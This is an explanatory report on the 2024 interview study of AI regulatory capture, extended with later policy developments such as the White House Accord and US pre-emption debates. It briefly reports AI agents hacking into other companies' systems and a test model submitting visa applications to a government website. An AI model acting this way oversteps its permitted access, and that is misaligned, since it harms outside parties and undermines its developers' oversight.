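# What AI companies want from policy: the findings of the 2024 regulatory capture study by Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande

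## What did the study ask, and how does it tell capture from legitimate influence?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes public policy to benefit itself at the public's expense. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms seek strict rules that keep newcomers out. Later scholars extended the term to cover rules that are too weak or not enforced, and influence on legislatures and courts as well as regulators.

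By 2023 people were freely using the term "regulatory capture" about artificial intelligence. The United States had begun to debate rules for general-purpose AI, meaning systems with a wide variety of uses rather than one task or sector, and companies played a large part. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) asks which policy outcomes in this debate would count as capture, which companies were trying to influence policy, and by what means. A policy outcome is anything a policy process produces, whether the content of rules, their enforcement, or the institutions that make and apply them. The paper cites a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found 120% more lobbyists working on AI issues in 2023 than in 2022. Industry employed 85% of the 2023 total.

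The paper appeared in October 2024 in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Kevin Wei, of Harvard Law School and the research organisation RAND, organised the project and did most of the writing. He and Carson Ezell conceived the study and collected the data. Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande, who like Ezell were at Harvard University, helped with data analysis, review and editing. They independently coded the interview transcripts, marking which topics came up where. Deshpande later worked on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit in Washington. The findings are the joint work of all four authors and are based on what their interviewees told them.

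### Seventeen interviews with outsiders

Wei held 17 online interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. One was a group interview, so there were slightly more than 17 interviewees. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at US think tanks, an advocacy group and a foundation, and four with experts in EU and UK civil society. Everyone spoke anonymously, and the paper labels the interviews R1 to R17.

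Wei and colleagues found these people through lists of AI policy experts, the staff pages of relevant institutions, web searches and personal referrals, and they aimed for a spread of backgrounds and ideologies. They contacted nobody who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI models. This limits what the study can show about what companies want, because its evidence comes from outsiders, some better informed than others. A congressional staffer hears what lobbyists ask for, and a think-tank researcher may meet them at dinners and panels, but neither sees a company decide its position.

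The team used anonymous interviews because most information about industry influence is not public, influence is hard to measure in numbers, and anonymity let people talk in more depth. They checked what interviewees told them against media reports and other public material. Ezell also reviewed the existing literature. A search for articles mentioning both AI policy and capture returned 255, of which 120 addressed industry influence on policy, often in a paragraph or less.

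Only one of the scripted questions dealt directly with company aims. Interviewees first defined the public-interest goals of AI regulation and named the kinds of companies involved. Wei then asked “what goals do industry actors have when they attempt to shape AI policy”, what changes those actors propose, and how the changes relate to the public-interest goals the interviewee had listed. Interviewees therefore judged the companies against their own lists of goals, which differed from person to person.

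The next questions in the script were about mechanisms of influence, the channels through which companies affect policy, such as lobbying. Wei and colleagues print the full protocol, in which Wei asks, for each mechanism, whether the interviewee has personally seen it in action and can give examples. The protocol has no similar follow-up questions about aims, although the format left Wei free to improvise them.

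Wei and Ezell drew up codes for regulatory goals, types of actor and mechanisms. Gabrieli and Deshpande applied the codes separately, and Wei and Ezell settled the disagreements. The four researchers report that disagreements were few but give no agreement statistic. They describe no codes for policy outcomes, which is why the paper has counts mainly for mechanisms. Agenda-setting, the shaping of which problems, goals and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of 17 interviews, and advocacy in 13. Most findings on outcomes have no numbers, only phrases like "the majority of interviewees", which could mean nine interviews or sixteen.

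Wei and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their sample was not random, though they argue that interview studies of this size or smaller have reached the point where more interviews add little, and that few people worked in the field at the time. They studied only harmful influence by companies on US policy for general-purpose AI. Because they excluded beneficial influence, the interviews cannot show how often industry input improves a rule. They also warn against treating the results as a forecast, since influence may work differently once rules are in force.

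### Four cases, one of them capture

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande define regulatory capture as occurring when a policy outcome both goes against the public interest and results from industry influence exerted on policymakers through particular mechanisms.

A hypothetical rule that makes companies test AI models for dangerous abilities before release can illustrate the distinction. If a developer, meaning a company that builds AI models or products, persuades an agency to drop the tests and the public is worse off, that is capture. If the developer instead persuades the agency to replace a test that does not work with one that does, there is no capture because the public gains, even though the developer may also save money. If the agency drops the tests on its own initiative because it misjudged the risk, the public loses and the industry may welcome the decision, but this is an ordinary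 policy failure because the industry did not influence it. If the agency adopts sound tests over the industry's objections, neither part of the definition is met, since there is no industry influence on the outcome and no harm to the public.

In the study's words, capture occurs “when these actors succeed”, so a company that merely wants a weak rule has not captured anything. Evidence about a company's aims can show what capture might look like. Showing that capture happened takes further evidence that the policy changed, that the company's influence changed it, and that the public lost as a result. In early 2024, most of the relevant rules were unwritten, so the interviewees could speak mostly about aims.

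Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande call some industry participation in policy both inevitable and desirable, because companies can give regulators technical expertise and a view of what is happening inside the firms and their systems. Both matter more than usual in AI, where governments have limited expertise of their own and companies hold the most advanced systems. Companies can also have honest reasons to help. R7, an expert at a technical research organisation, pointed out that badly designed regulation is bad for business.

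Useful and self-serving input are hard to separate because they tend to come together. R2, the former congressional staffer, recalled a hearing with witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired former senior officials with experience in preventing cybercrime. The witnesses offered “genuinely helpful information”, R2 said, “mixed in with things that fit the company's goals”. A legislator has to tell the two apart during the hearing, usually knowing less about the subject than the witness does.

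Telling capture from legitimate influence also requires a standard for what the public interest is, and the interviewees' answers varied. They named 14 distinct goals for AI regulation. Harm prevention came up in 15 of the 17 interviews and beneficial use in seven. Community empowerment and transparency came up in four each; innovation, accountability, fairness, resilience and rights protection in three each; competitiveness in two; and economic security, legal certainty, privacy and security in one each. Wei had asked for a brief answer, so an interviewee who did not mention privacy may still care about it. But the answers vary enough to make the definition of capture hard to apply.

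If start-ups successfully lobby for small developers to be exempt from testing, someone who puts harm prevention first may well call that capture, while someone who puts innovation first may think the policy process worked as it should. Even people who agree on preventing harm can disagree about which harms they mean, since one may have discrimination in mind and another catastrophic accidents. Wei and colleagues write that deciding which outcomes are “properly” capture is beyond the scope of the article, because the goals of regulating general-purpose AI are contested and sometimes conflict.

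They do sort possible outcomes by where in the policy process the damage occurs, with examples that Wei and colleagues draw from earlier research on capture, much of it about other industries:

- **Content.** Rules may be too weak to protect the public, or may not exist at all. They may protect established firms, set product standards that favour particular companies, or strike a poor balance between goals such as safety and justice.
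- **Enforcement.** Agencies may leave sound rules unenforced, make exceptions for particular companies, or pursue some firms harder than others.
- **Governance structures.** An agency may lack the money to do its job, or may have two mandates and fulfil only one. Uneven rules may let companies shop for the most lenient regime. The list also includes pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law, where the federal policy is the worse of the two.

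The scheme is useful mainly because it widens the search for capture. A strict law can look like a defeat for industry and still fail the public if the agency responsible for enforcing it has no staff.

### Had capture already happened?

Most of the interviewees did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI reflected capture in early 2024, though many worried about how much influence companies already had. Wei et al. likewise explicitly do not claim that industry has already captured US AI policy or inevitably will. They warn that accusations of capture in the middle of a debate can be premature and can confuse matters.

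Timing may explain part of this answer. No government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so there was not much to capture. But the absence of regulation is one of the outcomes the paper lists, so an interviewee who thought companies had already talked Congress out of acting could have said so. As with other findings on outcomes, the paper gives no count for "most".

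Two years later, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) gave a much more alarmed account in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances. They urge policymakers and the public to treat capture as an emergency.

Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection the researchers had made of articles about capture, and these supplied 79 of the 249 instances, about three per article. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They supplied 170 instances, a little over two per article, and 11 of them had none. Identifying a mechanism took a fair amount of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately, and they marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100. In 35 they had no mechanism in common. They then discussed the differences and dropped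 the labels they could not agree on.

A count like this cannot by itself show capture under the 2024 definition. A report of lobbying is evidence of influence, or at least of an attempt at it, but it leaves open whether any policy changed as a result and whether the public lost out. Some entries on the list are hardly influence on policymakers at all. Disregard for existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, was among the most frequent findings, but a company can break a law without influencing policy. Such disregard could still point to an enforcement failure if regulators looked away because of industry pressure, though the count does not establish that. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they do not seek to quantify the extent of capture and that their results do not address correlations or causal effects between the mechanisms and regulatory outcomes, so it is hard to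 conclude from the count that there is an emergency.

The examples they cite from other reporting support their alarm better. They describe an EU code of practice for general-purpose AI that grew weaker at each stage of drafting until its human-rights protections became optional, and a US administration that halted or dropped hundreds of enforcement cases over alleged corporate wrongdoing. These are outcomes, the kind of evidence the definition calls for, though each would need its own argument about who brought it about and who lost by it. Both also date from after the interviews, so the people who told Wei in early 2024 that capture had not happened could have been right then, even if it has happened since.

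*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tested the argument that industry input is worth having for its expertise. The study analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal dockets, the files that agencies open for proposed rules and requests for information. It excluded comments shorter than two pages and counted the sources cited in each remaining comment. At equal length, comments from government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the business rate, while businesses mostly cited websites.

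This result weakens the case for listening to companies as an especially good source of documented evidence, but it leaves the value of their private knowledge untested. Tran and colleagues measured citations, and an engineer's first-hand account of how a model fails in testing may cite nothing. Outsiders lack that kind of knowledge, and agencies find it the hardest to check. The business category is also broad, covering many kinds of firms with something to say about AI, not just developers. Trade associations, which often speak for those same firms, cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate, so some of the industry's documented case may come through them instead.

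Tran and colleagues find little support, in public comments alone, for the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material that nobody else can match. They cannot say what effect the comments had on regulators, since many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. They also repeat Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule matching what one group wanted is not by itself proof of capture. Carpenter is one of the scholars whose work Wei and colleagues adapted for their definition.

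## What do the interviewees say companies want from rules and their enforcement?

Most interviewees worried that companies would get rules that are too weak, or no rules at all. This differs from Stigler's account, in which firms seek strict rules, and from much of the public talk about AI. Companies using policy against their competitors came up in only three of the 17 interviews.

Most of the motives that interviewees saw behind company lobbying fit a wish for light rules. R16, who works at an EU think tank, spoke of "keeping regulatory burden . . . low", and R6, a policy analyst, spoke of maximising profit. R12, who leads a US think tank, thought companies wanted "to preserve the ability to research and deploy AI systems". But R10, an expert at a US think tank, mentioned regulatory certainty, which a strict law can provide as well as a lax one.

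Reports of opposition to all rules mainly concern groups that represent the AI industry or invest in it. R1, a congressional staffer, said trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. One interviewee mentioned the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates who shared its views on technology. The interviewee said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI, though that may not have been the firm's position. Wei and colleagues add, citing press reports, that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

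### Weak duties and exemptions

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande give a handful of examples, most from a single interview, of rules that exist but are too weak. The interviewees feared these outcomes, which is a little different from reporting that a company had asked for them.

R14, a researcher at an EU technology policy think tank, feared "weak requirements baked into legally binding requirements". A company might well prefer a weak law to none, because it would face few new costs and could tell customers and courts that it complies. Legislators who have just passed one AI law may also be slow to start on another.

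R2, the former congressional staffer, feared that legislators would create exemptions for particular companies. An exempt company avoids compliance costs that its competitors still pay. Legislators can exempt a company without naming it by limiting the exemption to firms of a certain size or with a certain type of licence, so that only a few qualify.

The study's most concrete examples concern the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024. Interviewees described industry attempts to weaken the Act during negotiations by defining its open-source exemption broadly and by raising its compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a model falls under stricter rules. Both changes would reduce the number of companies that have to follow the Act's duties without changing the duties themselves.

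A rough calculation shows how much a threshold can matter. Developers often estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change.

| Model | Calculation | Training compute (operations) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
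|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

The Act as adopted presumes that a general-purpose model above the 10²⁵ threshold poses "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the example, these extra duties apply only to the larger model, which has 400 billion parameters. Changing the exponent from 25 to 26 would exempt its developer from all of them, even though the duties would remain in the law. A model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach the higher threshold.

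A higher threshold can be the better choice. If the models it exempts turn out to be harmless, applying the stricter duties to them would cost money and protect nobody. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10²⁶ as the general threshold for reporting to the US government, so the number is not outlandish. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models. The Act allows the European Commission to move the threshold and to designate models below it for the stricter duties, so companies can keep arguing about the threshold long after the law has passed.

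The open-source exemption in the adopted Act is fairly narrow. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence, with its parameters public, do not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and to businesses that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. An openly released 400-billion-parameter model is therefore not exempt with the systemic-risk threshold at 10²⁵, but it would be with the threshold at 10²⁶, unless the Commission designated it separately.

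Two interviewees independently brought up Mistral, a French AI start-up that released open models, and Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. Wei and colleagues write that O was known as a critic of the technology industry, but that after co-founding Mistral he lobbied for a provision in the Act that would exempt the company from regulatory requirements. But the headline of the Bloomberg article they cite has O "joining" the start-up, and press reports usually name Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix as the founders and O as a founding adviser. Either role would have given him a reason to want the exemption.

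The Mistral case is good evidence that a company sought an exemption, but much weaker evidence of capture. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for the models underlying other AI products, which is close to what Mistral would have wanted, but the adopted Act has binding duties. Its open-source exemption helps any developer that releases open models, and many people with no stake in Mistral wanted such an exemption.

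### Duties for deployers and rules for uses

R15, a policy executive at an EU think tank, feared that lawmakers would shift requirements from developers to deployers, the companies that put AI products into use, often using another company's model. Suppose a bank buys access to a model and uses it to answer customers' questions. If the model gives customers the wrong interest rate, such a law would hold the bank responsible rather than the developer. The developer would avoid the cost of testing and the liability. The bank usually cannot see the training data or retrain the model, so it may be unable to fix the fault.

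Unlike the developer, though, the bank knows its customers and which mistakes would hurt them most. A sensible law would probably give duties to both, so a duty on deployers is not suspicious in itself, but it becomes suspicious when it falls on a company that cannot carry it out.

R5, an AI ethics researcher, said that when the conversation turns to police, military or surveillance uses of language models, developers "toss up their hands" and say that this has nothing to do with them. In R5's view, this lets them avoid both criticism and the thought that policymakers might regulate them for such uses.

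A related aim is to have rules for individual uses of AI instead of rules for general-purpose models. Three interviewees reported it, more than for most of the other aims: R6, R15 and R3, an academic who studies technology policy. Such a law might cover AI in hiring or lending but place no requirements on the underlying model, so a developer that sells its model to thousands of businesses would have few duties of its own.

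Companies have a reasonable argument for regulating specific uses of AI and not the technology itself. The same model can write a birthday poem or reject a job applicant, and only the second use calls for much legal protection. Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, made this case at a US Senate hearing in May 2023. Use-based rules leave harmless uses alone and let regulators who already understand hiring or medicine oversee AI in those fields.

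The argument is weaker for faults that start in the model, since every product built on it may inherit them. It is weaker still when the model has no deployer. In October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). The department processed none of them. A law on hiring or lending would not have applied. Nor would a duty on customers who deploy the model, because it was still in testing.

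Use-based rules also require somebody to decide which uses matter, and interviewees worried about who would decide. Grantmakers at a philanthropic foundation (R13) described a "battle for the soul of AI regulation". R5 feared that the rules would stress some goals and neglect particular rights or interests. R5 said companies steer attention, for example, by treating demographic diversity in generated text and images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics, when it is a small part of the problem. Labour markets, economic inequality and democratic control of AI get less attention as a result. This focus may appeal to developers because they can adjust an image generator much more easily than they can deal with the effects of their products on employment.

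This aim is hard to test because the interviewees' own goals for regulation varied so much that almost any law would give too little weight to something one of them cared about.

### Enforcement

Interviewees had less to say about enforcement. Wei and colleagues think this is probably because there were no rules on general-purpose AI to enforce yet. The interviewees who did discuss enforcement drew on what had happened with earlier technology companies.

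R13 talked about Facebook, which had let advertisers target housing ads by race. US law has banned racial discrimination in housing ads since 1968. But R13 said that rules of this kind had gone unenforced online "for sometimes like 10 years", because the enforcers did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to apply old rules to new technology. The longer the rules went unenforced, the more normal this seemed. Meanwhile, companies were building their systems without the old protections, which presumably makes those protections harder to restore.

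This is a believable account of how a law loses its force, but it is weak evidence of what companies want. R13 blamed the enforcers' lack of knowledge and capacity. Facebook may have gained from that without doing anything to cause it, in which case this was not capture. It would be different if companies had worked to keep the enforcers ignorant. R12 thought AI developers could do something like this by "stonewalling or slow-walking" officials' questions, but was describing a possibility rather than an actual case.

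R11, an economist at a US think tank, worried about companies that ignore the rules on purpose. R11 described Uber's approach as "let's just disrupt the taxi commissions and then they have to legalize us". A company following this model launches without permission and wins so many customers that shutting it down would be unpopular. It then asks for a new law that permits what it is already doing. The company relies on weak enforcement to give it time to grow.

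Uber is an awkward example for a study of capture, because its supporters could say that the taxi commissions were the captured regulators. Wei and colleagues cite research by L. Adler on Boston, where this accusation helped legitimise deregulating the ride-for-hire industry. Companies can evidently use accusations of capture to get rid of rules they dislike.

None of the interviewees thought that companies were seeking regulatory capture through governance structures at the time, for instance by keeping an agency underfunded or influencing which body makes the rules.

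### Self-regulation and the White House Accord

R8, an executive at a US advocacy group, feared that regulation would go no further than self-regulation, meaning voluntary commitments that no law enforces. Under self-regulation, a company can choose what to promise and when, and can later drop a promise without breaking the law. R9, an executive at a US think tank, said that when companies announce such commitments, they in effect set the agenda for regulation. The study's examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is the company's own safety policy, and the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

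Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande add in a footnote that self-regulation can often be beneficial, and that they do not mean to suggest companies join such commitments thoughtlessly. Companies can act sooner than legislators and can try out a safety test before anyone writes it into law.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and argues against having any central government regulator for AI. It grants that the leading AI companies might capture such a regulator, but AI also threatens the income of other established groups, such as lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry, and they too would have reason to pressure the regulator. A strict AI law could protect lawyers from competition while doing little for their clients. This is a fair warning, although private governance also risks capture if the companies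 pay the people who check on them.

The US government has relied heavily on voluntary commitments since the interviews. Fifteen companies had signed the 2023 commitments, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary for developers, Newsday reported.

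On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The companies promise to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also promise internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by an independent board committee. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

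The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has now agreed to do:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
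- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to monitor models' alignment, roughly whether they behave as their developers intend, and to keep them out of systems they should not enter. But the January standards are internal, and each company hires its own auditor. In 2024, R3 worried that AI auditors might not be independent enough or might have bad incentives. R6 thought auditors could be influenced just by attending the same events as people in the industry, and suggested independent funding.

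The government has sounded stricter about incidents. After Anthropic's disclosures in October, the task force told all AI companies to report security incidents immediately and repair the harm, and called this "not optional". Curi and colleagues noted that it did not make clear what would happen to a company that didn't comply. Without a penalty, the demand may differ little in practice from a voluntary commitment.

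The Accord looks a lot like what R8 feared. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it made industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to the safety failures. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans.

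It is less clear whether companies brought this about. The president opposes federal AI legislation and Congress has reached no agreement, so the government had its own reasons to settle for promises. Among the signatories, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the Accord a start, and its text refers to possible future "laws or regulations". Calling it capture would require evidence that company influence kept a better law from passing.

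The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, which began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Its chair, Jay Clayton, may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Companies would then help run the body that sets the standards, which none of the interviewees in early 2024 thought companies wanted.

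## Do companies want pre-emption and delay?

Pre-emption appears in the 2024 study only in a table of possible outcomes. Wei and colleagues took it from a 2013 work by Carpenter, not from an interview, and classed it under governance structures, which no interviewee thought companies were trying to capture. But the scripted question about companies' aims was open-ended, so no interviewee had to say whether companies wanted to override state laws, and their silence is weaker evidence against this aim than a denial would have been.

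The interviews contain a little more about delay. Wei and colleagues use the term "procedural obstruction" for deliberately using procedure to hold up policymakers, for example by stalling a standards committee or filing repeated lawsuits. Only R16, from an EU think tank, raised it, suggesting that some companies could be slowing down the bodies that write AI standards. R12's remark about "slow-walking" was about answers to officials' questions. Neither was talking about asking legislators to postpone a law, which is ordinary lobbying.

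### The requests of March 2025

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI and Google replied on 13 March, and both asked for pre-emption.

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. Officials would learn about the companies' models and their risks. Participating companies would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection from some liability. They would also get relief from state rules on the security of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), so a company could escape binding state duties without taking on binding federal ones.

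Lehane's example of such a state rule was SB 1047, a California safety bill the governor had vetoed six months earlier. Lehane also counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had proposed that year. Most state bills never become law, so the figure greatly overstates how many rules a company would have to follow.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked the administration to support pre-emption of state laws "that affect frontier AI models". This was broader than OpenAI's request because it covered more than security and did not depend on a company joining anything. Google wanted a "unified national framework" in place of the state laws, but its request did not specify any duties for developers. Elsewhere in the submission, Google argued for regulating specific applications, the approach three interviewees had said companies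 preferred.

The companies argue partly that following many different laws is costly. NetChoice (2025), a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, wrote that a 50-state patchwork creates "impossible compliance burdens". Another argument is about who should decide. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that developers do not train a separate model for each state, so a state rule about training may change the product for the whole country. The Supreme Court has tolerated some spillover of this kind, in a case about California's rules on how farmers keep pigs, but the article argues that the facts of that case do not carry over to AI.

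Lehane also argued that state laws could put American companies at a disadvantage because the laws are easier to enforce against them than against Chinese companies. The same is true of most American laws, including federal ones, so this is as much an argument for light rules as for uniform ones.

The case for a single rule is strong when two states make incompatible demands about training, but weaker when a company can follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a developer that always reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines.

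### What Congress and the president did

The House of Representatives went further than OpenAI or Google had asked. In May 2025 it passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The moratorium covered far more than frontier models, and LawAI, a legal research institute, writes that it would have replaced those state laws with "essentially nothing". On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

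Not all developers supported the moratorium. Anthropic called it "too blunt an instrument" in *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan*, but also said it would ideally like a single national standard for transparency.

President Trump then backed pre-emption, declaring in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". In December he signed an executive order on a national AI policy, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Pre-emption still required an act of Congress, as Lehane's submission had noted, but Trump could put pressure on the states. He had the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge their AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding.

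The order also had two presidential advisers draft a recommendation for Congress. One speaker, as reported in Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), described the recommendation as three pages long, with very broad pre-emption and very little federal policy.

In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a fuller replacement that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI opposed the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

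In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to be transparent and undergo independent assessments. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Peters praised it for setting uniform standards in place of a patchwork of state laws. The House sent the bill to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

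In December 2026 the states still have their AI laws, and Congress has not passed a general federal replacement. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports on a debate about pre-emption between a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change, though a federal standard could follow. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the president, who favours light regulation, could veto any bill.

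### Anthropic's draft bill

By June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both saying that binding federal rules should come before pre-emption. In its policy framework, Anthropic (2026) says that Congress should not pre-empt state law unless it passes a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, it says, pre-emption should cover only the specific functions that Congress takes over, and any ambiguity should favour the states.

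In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would override some state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

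To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Critics objected most to the evaluators and the blocking power. The draft sets no standards or licensing for evaluators, so a developer could shop around for a lenient one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned of "evaluator shopping" in its own framework and suggested that the government publish standards and explore licensing. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER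 Act and read as if Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that pre-emption should be "scalpel-like" and that the company would revise the wording, in particular to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought this was better than defending the draft but still unacceptable, because the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had set as its condition.

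On 7 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it, and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He conceded that the text's pre-emption terms were too broad and said that federal rules should mainly be a floor, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

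If Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports as a floor, New York could keep its stricter 72-hour deadline, which it would lose if the 15 days were a ceiling. A company that wants one rule for the whole country needs a ceiling, so under Amodei's position, companies would miss out on much of what they hope to gain from pre-emption.

### Would pre-emption be capture?

Under the study's test, a request for pre-emption counts as capture only if Congress grants it because of the companies' influence and the public is worse off as a result. The proposed 2025 moratorium was not capture, because the Senate removed it.

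Whether pre-emption leaves the public worse off depends mostly on what replaces the state laws. If the replacement is binding, covers the same risks and is at least as strict, people in states with AI laws lose little and people in other states gain protection. The moratorium had no such replacement, and OpenAI's first proposal had only a voluntary replacement.

OpenAI later made a quite different request in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which proposed that Congress override state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. The framework would include risk evaluations, annual outside audits, incident reporting and enforceable consequences for violations. The most capable models would also need an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, before release.

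However, CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The public's protection would then depend on CAISI's budget, and the study's table lists a poorly funded agency as another outcome. A developer might also benefit from answering CAISI's questions slowly if the deadline were tight.

The AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* argues that replacing state laws with weak federal standards can work as a moratorium, because it stops states from passing strict ones. Anthropic's draft had this problem because it would override state laws on third-party evaluation without setting federal standards for evaluators.

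Copying the existing state laws into federal law would only partly solve the problem. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that only the modest state frontier bills became law, and these mirror what the industry already does. A federal ceiling at that level would keep today's protections but stop states from adding to them as AI becomes more capable.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would leave states with full authority until Congress "enacts and implements" a strong framework. If state laws lapsed when the president signed the bill, there might be no one enforcing any rules while the federal agency was still hiring.

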